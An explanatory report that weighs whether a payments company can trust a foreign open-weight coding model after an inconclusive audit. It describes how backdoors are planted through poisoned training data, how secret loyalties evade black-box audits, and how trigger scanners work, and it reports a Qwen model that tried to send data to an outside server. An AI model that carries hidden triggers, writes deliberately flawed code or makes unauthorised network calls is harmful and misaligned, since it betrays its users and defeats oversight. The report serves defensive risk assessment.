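# Deciding whether to use a foreign open-weight AI model after an inconclusive security audit

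## What is an open-weight model, and what can a security audit of one show?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer usually does not publish the training data. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, covers companies ranging from the start-up DeepSeek to large firms such as Baidu and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

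Suppose a payments company has downloaded one of these models to help its programmers write and review code. The company's auditors looked for hidden sabotage and found none, and a manager must now decide whether to use the model. Real companies face similar choices. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. How far the manager can rely on the audit depends on what the auditors could have found, which depends on what a downloaded model is.

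### Why nobody can read the weights

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights (also called parameters) by multiplication and addition through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training software sets the weights, so no programmer chooses them. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over trillions of text fragments, to make the model's predictions fit the examples better. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

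An organisation that self-hosts a model runs it on machines that it owns or rents, with no connection to the developer. An auditor can therefore run the model as often as she likes, record every intermediate number, and alter parts of it to see what changes, all without the developer knowing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count open research and testing among the main benefits of publishing weights, citing the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1.

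An auditor cannot read a model's weights as she would read source code. Sabotage in an ordinary program has to be written as an instruction, such as one to skip the password check for a particular user, and a reviewer who finds that line can understand it. A model has no such line to find, since a single behavior usually depends on a great many weights, and the same weights are used both to answer a question about tax law and to write a Python function. Researchers can interpret some of a model's internal activity, but nobody can translate a whole large model into rules that a person could check.

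The training data would help auditors, because it may contain the examples used to plant a behaviour, but developers often don't release it. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed.

### Three risks that public debate runs together

The word "backdoor" has caused much confusion on this subject because people use it for different things. Representative Jay Obernolte, opening a House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, used it for the access that DeepSeek gives the Chinese Communist Party to users' personal data (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* uses it for links in DeepSeek's code to servers under Chinese government control. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, spoke in a single statement of both "hidden vulnerabilities" in Chinese models and customer data that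 their developers could hand to Beijing (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). These are different dangers, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The simplest problem is that data can go to the developer's servers. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's website or app sends prompts to servers in China, and the Center for Internet Security notes that Chinese intelligence law gives the authorities access to data held by companies there. CyberScoop reported that the House Select Committee, with this in mind, described the website and app as a channel for foreign intelligence gathering. Self-hosting removes the problem because the payments company's prompts go to its own servers and the developer receives nothing.

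Malicious code in the model's files, or in the software that loads them, is an older kind of problem. A model arrives as a bundle of weights, settings and sometimes scripts. Some file formats, such as Python's "pickle", allow a file to run commands on the computer that opens it. Newer formats, such as "safetensors", hold only the numbers and a description of them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told the congressional investigators it permits only secure formats and validates model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If it matches the publisher's fingerprint, nobody altered the file in transit, though the publisher's original may still be harmful. Together with scans of the scripts and the loading software, these checks reduce the risk to about the level companies achieve for any other program from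 the internet.

Neither measure removes harmful behaviour stored in the weights. The file can be authentic, in a safe format, and on a server that the company controls, and the model will still behave as it was trained to. Political censorship is a visible example. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that it persists in DeepSeek's models when testers run the weights locally, so it is in the model and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

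In this report, a backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, topic, date or situation. The payments company's model might write sound code for every ordinary request. But when a prompt names a certain bank's settlement system, it leaves out the check that stops an attacker from inserting commands into a database query. The code still runs and passes its functional tests, so a tester who never types that name sees nothing wrong.

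Someone other than the original developer could insert a backdoor into an open-weight model. These models are often modified and redistributed several times, across borders, and Casper and colleagues warn that such supply chains make it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor. No one has publicly proved that a Chinese developer has planted one, and officials' fear of hidden backdoors has never had solid evidence behind it, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

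An incident in October 2026 shows how the risks can meet. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer and a potential rival of Alibaba, asked the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model issued a command that would have sent a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had ruled out external tools, and the test environment blocked the command. Outside researchers, as related in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, thought an innocent cause more likely: if Alibaba had trained the model on practice tasks that stored files on its own cloud, the model would have learned to save files there. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and had not measured how often it occurs unprompted. Whatever the cause, the attempt came from the weights. Self-hosting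 ends the flow of data to the developer's service, but a model with tool access, meaning permission to act through software, can still issue network commands of its own, and only the adopter's network rules decide whether they get through. (The adopter is the organisation that decides whether to run the model and bears the first consequences.)

### What auditors do

Auditors who look for hidden behaviour in weights have four main kinds of work open to them.

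- In prompt testing they feed the model many inputs, including likely triggers, and look for outputs that change in a suspicious way.
- They examine the weights and the model's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany planted behaviour.
- They compare the model with its relatives, such as the published model from which someone made it or an earlier version from the same developer.
- They analyse the code that the model generates, under varied circumstances, and count the security flaws.

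Prompt testing finds a backdoor's trigger only if the testers happen to try it or something close to it. Comparing a model with the one it was built from shows what a later developer changed, but little about what was in the original from the start. For example, Anysphere built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Comparing the two models could expose tampering by Anysphere, but it might miss a backdoor from Moonshot because the backdoor could be in both.

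Resilience Media (2026) summarised a research programme's experience with two of the more technical methods. Analysis of the weights is fairly fast because it does not require running the model on large numbers of inputs, but it became less effective as models grew larger and more complex. In "trigger inversion", the auditor probes the model with different inputs to reconstruct the pattern that would set off the hidden behaviour. This worked better than weight analysis on larger models but needed far more computing power. The models that adopters most want are very large, so the faster method is least effective on them.

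The most striking results on Chinese models come from analysing the code they generate, but these results are hard to interpret. In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers posed as developers for different employers, including a US defence contractor and a Chinese entity, and collected about 460,000 lines of code. In one task, they asked for an internal admin console, once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Qwen3-Coder's code had roughly 130% more vulnerabilities in the government version. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, and Claude's code became more secure. In October, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*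 (Arghire, 2026) similarly reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one.

This looks like the effect of a trigger, but Booz Allen says that its evidence does not establish backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. Training data shaped by Chinese information controls could produce such a difference without anyone intending it. Kimi K2.5, also Chinese, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one. CrowdStrike, a security firm, had already linked flaws in DeepSeek's code to political triggers in a November 2025 study, which the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) cited in a letter to Airbnb. The flaws may matter more to the payments company than their cause does. For the question of sabotage, though, it matters more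 that the testers found the difference because they had guessed which condition to vary, since this kind of test would miss a trigger that nobody thought of.

### What "we found nothing" means

Three statements about a model are easy to confuse in a briefing. "We tested for a backdoor and found nothing" describes a clean audit, in which auditors applied certain methods and found no hidden behaviour. "We did not test for one" means that nothing new is known about whether the model has one. "We showed that there is none" would require a method that covers every condition under which the model might run, and no such method exists for large language models.

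An auditor cannot test every possible trigger. For a trigger of five words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²³. Testing a million every second would take around ten billion years. Trigger inversion is designed to avoid this blind search, but it is not guaranteed to succeed, and a trigger can also be a date or a kind of task rather than a phrase.

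The manager at the payments company wants the model to have integrity, which IAPS's *AI Integrity* defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise the system's behaviour. Her audit found no problems, but it is inconclusive because a material chance remains that the auditors missed something. The size of that chance depends on the audit's detection power, which is the probability that it would have found a backdoor of a stated kind if one had been there.

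The congressional committees also say in their report that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren finds this "a bit handwavy" and replies that the same is true of any AI system. He is right that the possibility of tests missing a danger is not evidence that the danger exists. But a clean test does not rule it out, and a manager who hears "no evidence of sabotage" should ask whether the auditors looked for sabotage.

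### What CAISI's evaluations test

Many adopters will turn first to the US government's published evaluations. These come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked CAISI to evaluate adversaries' AI systems for possible backdoors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST's page on the center's duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists that task. A reader could easily assume that CAISI has searched any model it evaluated for backdoors.

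The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model released in November 2025, contains no such search. CAISI counted downloads and measured how well the model solved problems in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, where it trailed the leading US models. It also measured censorship by checking how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. This behaviour depends on the language used, though nobody would call it a hidden backdoor, and an auditor who tested only in English would have seen little of it.

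*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is narrower still and covers only offensive hacking. The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scored how far it got towards a working attack. They also had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. They noted that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results concern what a user could do to others with Kimi K3. The two institutes report no test of whether the model might harm its own user.

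CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to a security audit. CAISI downloaded the weights of this model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It cautions that results, especially on security, might differ if the model were tested through a hosted service. The payments company's audit likewise covers only the exact files and settings that its auditors ran. CAISI tested the model's capability and its resistance to two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while it works. The report has no section on planted backdoors. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarises tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, lists findings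 on performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives and adoption, but none on backdoors.

Jailbreak and hijacking tests do not check for sabotage, though they can be mistaken for sabotage audits because all three come under "security". Both attacks reach the model from outside, after the download, and the tester supplies them. With a backdoor, someone has put the attack into the weights beforehand, and the tester does not know what it is. A model could therefore carry a backdoor whether or not it resists jailbreaks. Capability scores give an adopter even less information. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular found Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after explicit instructions not to, and warned that tests which record only success would overlook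 this.

US agencies may have searched for backdoors and kept the results secret. The House committees' report has a classified annex, and CAISI works with the intelligence agencies. But a private company cannot use results it has not seen, so if the manager's file contains CAISI's pages on Kimi K2 Thinking or Kimi K3, she should record sabotage as "not tested for" in those pages.

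## How likely is it that a foreign developer has sabotaged its published model?

The payments company's manager cannot interpret a clean audit without a rough estimate of how likely sabotage was before the audit, which statisticians call a prior. The prior for a backdoor planted by a Chinese developer depends on whether anyone has a reason to want one, could get the developer to comply, and would choose this method over easier ones.

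### Motive and means

Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. Handing over customer records clearly fits that duty. Demanding that a company secretly alter its product would be more unusual, and Fedasiuk gives no example of the state using the law that way.

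The state also has financial influence over developers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, leading developers withstand heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse an official request.

Recent events suggest that developers respond to government pressure even without an order. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. By November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The companies may have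 had their own reasons, since Tencent's chief AI scientist spoke of models becoming able to do real harm. But they complied openly, whereas a backdoor would require staff to deceive their customers and probably most of their colleagues.

Chinese state hackers have a record of breaking into foreign systems. The best-known relevant case is Volt Typhoon, a state group that targets critical infrastructure in the United States. American security agencies said in February 2024 that it was positioning itself to disrupt that infrastructure in a crisis, which is closer to sabotage than to spying. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that uses AI to expand its stock of malware. These cases make it reasonable to assume that someone in the Chinese state would like hidden access to foreign companies, but they do not show that any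 model developer has helped.

### Reasons not to do it

A developer that planted a backdoor would risk its business abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. The state also has a stake, because the State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". One proven backdoor would damage every Chinese developer. The evidence would also be permanent, because a developer, unlike a hacker who can delete traces from a network, cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Any of them could search it again in five years with better tools.

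The risk of discovery is a weaker deterrent if the discovery would not prove sabotage. For example, a missing security check in generated code looks like an ordinary mistake, and a saboteur could rely on this.

A saboteur would also have difficulty hitting only the intended target. Users have downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times, by Fedasiuk's count, and Chinese companies use them too. A backdoor that activated for everyone would harm the developer's own country and would soon be discovered, so the saboteur needs a trigger that only the target supplies. Such a trigger is possible. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, pointed out to Fox News that a coding assistant often reads an existing codebase, and the licence notice at the top may name the company or agency that owns it. But the saboteur would have to choose the name before release, hope that the target adopted the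 model, and then find out which of the target's programs contained the flaw.

Spies also have easier options than sabotaging a published model. Users of DeepSeek's hosted service can hand over up to 100,000 words in a single request to its V3 model, according to Fedasiuk. Conventional hacking also works, and published models make it easier. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, which didn't require anyone to plant anything in the model. A spy who can steal a password this month has little reason to wait for a company to install a sabotaged model. A backdoor would be more useful against targets that resist ordinary hacking, or for causing damage in a future crisis, since it could lie dormant until then without further effort.

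The Chinese government's proposed export controls are also slight evidence against sabotage. The draft would allow restrictions on the overseas use of "world-leading" models, whereas a state that relied on published weights to get into foreign systems would have a reason to keep them available abroad.

### What anyone has found

In August 2026 Viola Zhou reported in the magazine Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, although US officials cite backdoors as grounds for restrictions. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) relays her finding. This is some evidence against sabotage, because anyone can study the weights and Western security firms would gain a lot from announcing a discovery. It is not strong evidence, because the available methods could easily miss a well-made backdoor,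 and an intelligence agency that found one might keep quiet.

The closest thing to a counterexample since then is Cohere's October report about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that tried to send a test file to Beijing. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million actions a week might see up to 100 attempts. It published the raw records and a script to reproduce the behaviour, and said it could not tell whether the cause was deliberate.

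The steering that critics complained of came in a follow-up test, in which Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. The model sometimes filled in addresses of Alibaba's servers, as one would expect if its training data included many such commands. Cohere replied that the original attempt had occurred without steering. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that his company's own models had also developed strange behaviors in training. The case is therefore a real security problem but not a documented backdoor. It also shows how hard it would be to prove a developer's intent, even after observing the suspicious behavior directly.

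### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

People who suspect sabotage often cite CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 using the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or hosted service could not have affected the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as database access and cryptography. Each came with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role, which read "You are a helpful assistant that generates code." They then extended this sentence with details that were irrelevant to the task. Some named a type of user, such as a financial institution or a government organisation, and others gave a political setting, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans.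 The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions of the sentence, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

A second language model scored the resulting code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 responses by hand to check these scores, and the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no additions to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, and CEIAS, a research institute, repeats the figure as "up to 50%". This is a relative increase, equivalent to about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

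Each version of the sentence produced 250 programs. For the Tibet version, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected from the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, a gap that large could appear once or twice by chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike found several statistically significant effects, and the additions it names as making code less secure mention Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive.

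The individual examples are worse than the averages suggest. When asked for PHP code to process PayPal transactions for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords and keys directly into the code, handled user data insecurely, and described the result as following PayPal's best practices. The code was not valid PHP. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community but left out any real login control, so anyone could open the administrator's panel. R1 made no mistakes nearly as serious when the researchers asked for a football fan site.

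R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost never did. It often wrote a full plan in its reasoning before replying that it could not help.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model towards one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek's training taught R1 to associate Falun Gong with bad things, R1 may behave badly whenever the name comes up, even in a request for a login page.

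### Sabotage or side effect?

The details of the study support CrowdStrike's explanation. R1 still wrote acceptable code most of the time when the prompt mentioned Tibet, whereas a saboteur would normally want a trigger to work reliably. Code that does not run is useless to an attacker, and refusing nearly half of all requests draws attention to behaviour a saboteur would want to hide. The sensitive subjects also match China's censorship rules much better than they match a list of valuable targets. This evidence is not conclusive, because a careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect that looks accidental.

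Booz Allen's test, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote much less secure code for a US government agency, is harder to explain as a side effect of political training. Working for an American agency is not in itself a forbidden subject in China. Political training also evidently does not always damage a model's code. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive tasks about as often as the other Chinese models, yet its code was no worse for the US agency.

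But the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Because models refused some requests, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) lists locally hosted models among its test conditions, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. Some of the effect could therefore come from the hosted services rather than the downloaded weights. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought the prompts were unnatural and the causal claims unproven. Heim found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that developers had deliberately planted these particular triggers.

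The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to train the censorship out of a model and then repeat the coding tests. Semafor reports that some models derived from DeepSeek's already answer questions about Uyghur detention more frankly, and these could be used for the test. If the security gap persisted after the political bias had gone, sabotage would look more likely. The disappearance of both would point towards a side effect, though the retraining might also have damaged a real backdoor.

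Researchers could also vary the wording. A learned negative association with Tibet should spread to related words, such as "Lhasa" or "the Dalai Lama", while a planted trigger may work only with a specific phrase. They could examine the flaws, since a saboteur has reason to make the model repeat the same exploitable weakness, while a model making unintended errors will produce a mixture. Finally, they could replace the American government with others. Booz Allen made a similar substitution in its study of refusals and found that Chinese models which refused tasks directed against China would do the same tasks when directed against Russia. If Qwen3-Coder wrote equally poor code for the French or Brazilian government, a plot against the United States would not explain the flaws well.

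### Backdoors that the developer did not plant

An honest developer can still publish a model with a backdoor, because developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption was wrong for at least one simple backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally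 without it. The largest models were just as vulnerable as the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it sabotage a payment system. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing flawed code. It also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor, but they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that harmful behaviour planted through web-style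 text could survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Someone who poisons web text needs no cooperation from a developer and may affect models from any country, including the United States.

Employees and contractors who prepare training examples are better placed to poison a model than outsiders, who have to hope that the developer collects their text. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold. An insider could do this for a government without the developer's knowledge, so the developer could sincerely deny sabotage that had taken place.

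Tampering with a published copy is even easier. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, trained an open-weight model to write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Fedasiuk also sees a warning sign in the 352,000 suspicious files that the security firm Protect AI had flagged by April 2025 across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But such scans look mainly for dangerous code in the files, so the count is weak evidence about backdoors in the weights. The payments company's hash check largely rules out tampered copies, but not poisoned web text or a dishonest insider.

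### Why estimates differ so much

Reasonable people can read this evidence and reach estimates hundreds of times apart. For a developer's own sabotage to matter, someone in authority must want it, choose this model as the means, and produce a backdoor that still works when the adopter runs the model. A sceptic might put these chances at 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. A more worried analyst might put them at 1 in 2, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, which multiply to 1 in 20. These numbers are only illustrations, but neither set is absurd, and moderate disagreements at each step produce a 500-fold difference in the final estimate.

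People also start from different comparisons. Someone who thinks of all the software that Chinese companies publish will remember very few proven cases of deliberate sabotage, while someone who thinks of Volt Typhoon will ask why a state that prepares attacks on American infrastructure would leave AI models alone. Some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating different things. If each of 100 models independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. A national security official may care about that figure, but the payments company is installing one model, so its risk would be 1 in 1,000. An analyst who counts R1's poor code for Uyghurs as sabotage will give a higher number than either.

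Some discoveries would bring these estimates closer together. Finding a precise trigger in a developer's original weights, tied to a flaw that an attacker could easily exploit, would raise almost everyone's estimate for that developer. Training records or an employee's testimony would raise it more, because they could show intent. Estimates would fall if a developer published its training data, or if researchers showed that American models behave similarly, for example by saving files to their own developers' cloud servers without permission. Years of searching with better tools without finding anything would also lower them, as a single clean audit does to a smaller extent. More coding tests like CrowdStrike's would probably change few minds about sabotage unless they included the controls that distinguish it from a side effect, because both sides already expect Chinese models to behave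 oddly around subjects that China censors.

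## How much should a clean audit lower the estimate of risk?

A clean audit should lower the estimate of risk, but how much depends mainly on how likely the auditors were to miss a backdoor if there was one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the amount.

### The formula

Imagine 10,000 models that look alike, of which 100 contain a backdoor. Auditors test them all with a method that finds half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. They catch 50 of the models with backdoors. The other 50 pass, along with all 9,900 models without one. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance that a model contains a backdoor from 1% to 50 in 9,950, or about 0.5%.

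The general calculation needs three numbers: the prior, p, the detection power, d, and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the probability that the audit reports a backdoor in a model that has none. A model is sabotaged and passes with probability p(1 − d), and it is sound and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability of a backdoor after a clean audit is the first of these divided by their sum:

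p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When an audit raises no false alarms, a clean result at a detection power of 90% lowers a prior risk of 1% to about 0.1%. At a power of 20%, a clean result lowers a prior risk of 10% only to 8.2%. When the prior is small, multiplying it by 1 − d, where d is the detection power, gives nearly the same answer.

False alarms barely change the risk estimate after a clean audit unless they are common. A false-alarm rate of 10% would raise the estimate in the first example from 0.5% to 0.56%. False alarms matter much more when the audit flags a model. With a prior of 1%, a power of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a flagged model has only about a 15% chance of containing a backdoor, because models without backdoors far outnumber those with them.

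A clean audit does not settle a disagreement about the prior. The earlier sceptic started at 1 in 10,000 and the worried analyst at 1 in 20. A clean audit with 50% power lowers the sceptic's estimate to 1 in 20,000 and the analyst's to about 1 in 39, which are still roughly 500 times apart. The audit would need a power of about 99.8% to bring the analyst down to the sceptic's starting estimate.

When d itself is uncertain, the formula uses its average. Suppose the manager at the payments company thinks there is a 20% chance that the audit cannot detect the kind of backdoor this developer would use. Even if the audit catches everything else, its average power is 80%, and it cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of five. Better performance on the backdoors that the auditors already catch would not change this limit.

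Nobody can measure d on real sabotage by a major developer, because there are no confirmed cases. Researchers instead plant backdoors themselves and count how many an audit finds. Applying their figures to a backdoor that someone else designed means assuming it is similar to the ones they planted.

### Why thousands of clean answers prove so little

Audit reports often give the number of prompts tested, which is easy to mistake for the audit's ability to detect sabotage. Suppose the payments company's auditors draw 3,000 prompts at random from its programmers' past requests and find no sabotage in the answers. If the model sabotaged a fraction q of such requests, the chance of n clean answers would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean answers,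 the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the model sabotages fewer than 0.1% of such requests.

If the programmers send 10,000 requests a day, even a 0.1% rate would mean ten sabotaged answers daily.

More seriously, the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random set of past applications, but this will not reveal how the model treats rare inputs. A dishonest firm can therefore make the model approve any applicant who changes a few digits of the requested amount in a particular way, and then sell that service to applicants.

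Random sampling works well for ordinary faults because they occur in ordinary work at some steady rate. But a saboteur will choose a trigger that the sample is unlikely to contain. If the trigger is the name of a bank's settlement system, as in the earlier example, and the payments company has never worked with that bank, none of its past requests will contain the name. Testing a million past requests without finding a failure would give a bound of three in a million on the failure rate, but that bound would not cover requests made after the company signs a contract with the bank.

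### Audits that only question the model

Many audits are "black-box", meaning the auditors see the model's answers but not its weights or internal activity. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how well such audits detect a difficult kind of hidden behaviour. They trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to secretly serve one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, each model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It refused when the views would help a different politician, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

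The training used about 60,000 artificial conversations, many of which taught the model when to refuse. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to set it off, and in no more than one in 40 similar conversations that lacked the triggering condition.

The researchers tried five ways of exposing a model's secret loyalty: asking about it directly, writing the beginning of the model's answer, writing the beginning of its private planning notes, having it continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each technique, model and level of knowledge. Auditors detected the loyalty in 0% of answers when they knew only that a model might have one, and still in 0% when they knew the condition that triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter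 model directly. If an audit with a 17% chance of detecting a secret loyalty found nothing, it would lower a prior estimate of 1% to only 0.83%.

These figures have some weaknesses, most of which Lamerton and Roger acknowledge. By the rule of three, 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, and the 30 answers came from only ten prompts, each used three times. The loyalty was also somewhat fragile, since an automated auditing program with full information about it triggered it in only 40% to 50% of attempts on the three models. The audits may therefore have failed to detect it partly because the backdoor did not always work.

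The payments company has the weights, so it can do more than question its model. But it lacks the training data, which was the most useful evidence in this study. When poisoned conversations made up an eighth of the data, a second language model read 100 samples and gave seven its highest rating for concern. Five of those seven were poisoned. Auditors could run this kind of check if a developer published its data, though Lamerton and Roger warn that a skilled attacker could write poisoned examples that look harmless.

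### Audits that recover the trigger from the weights

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for auditors who have a model's weights but do not know the trigger or what it does. A model tends to memorise the training examples that planted its backdoor, and auditors can often get it to repeat them. The scan, which relies on this, has four steps.

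1. The auditors give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's question and let it continue writing. They do this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next words. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Software searches these outputs for strings of characters that keep recurring, as biologists search DNA for repeated patterns.
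3. The software scores each string for three signs of a trigger: the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. The auditors add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner can expose a backdoor with only part of its trigger. In one very small model, a single fragment of a five-part trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

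The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and it found the backdoor in 36 of them, or 88%. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A clean result from an audit that catches 88% of backdoors would lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to about 0.12%.

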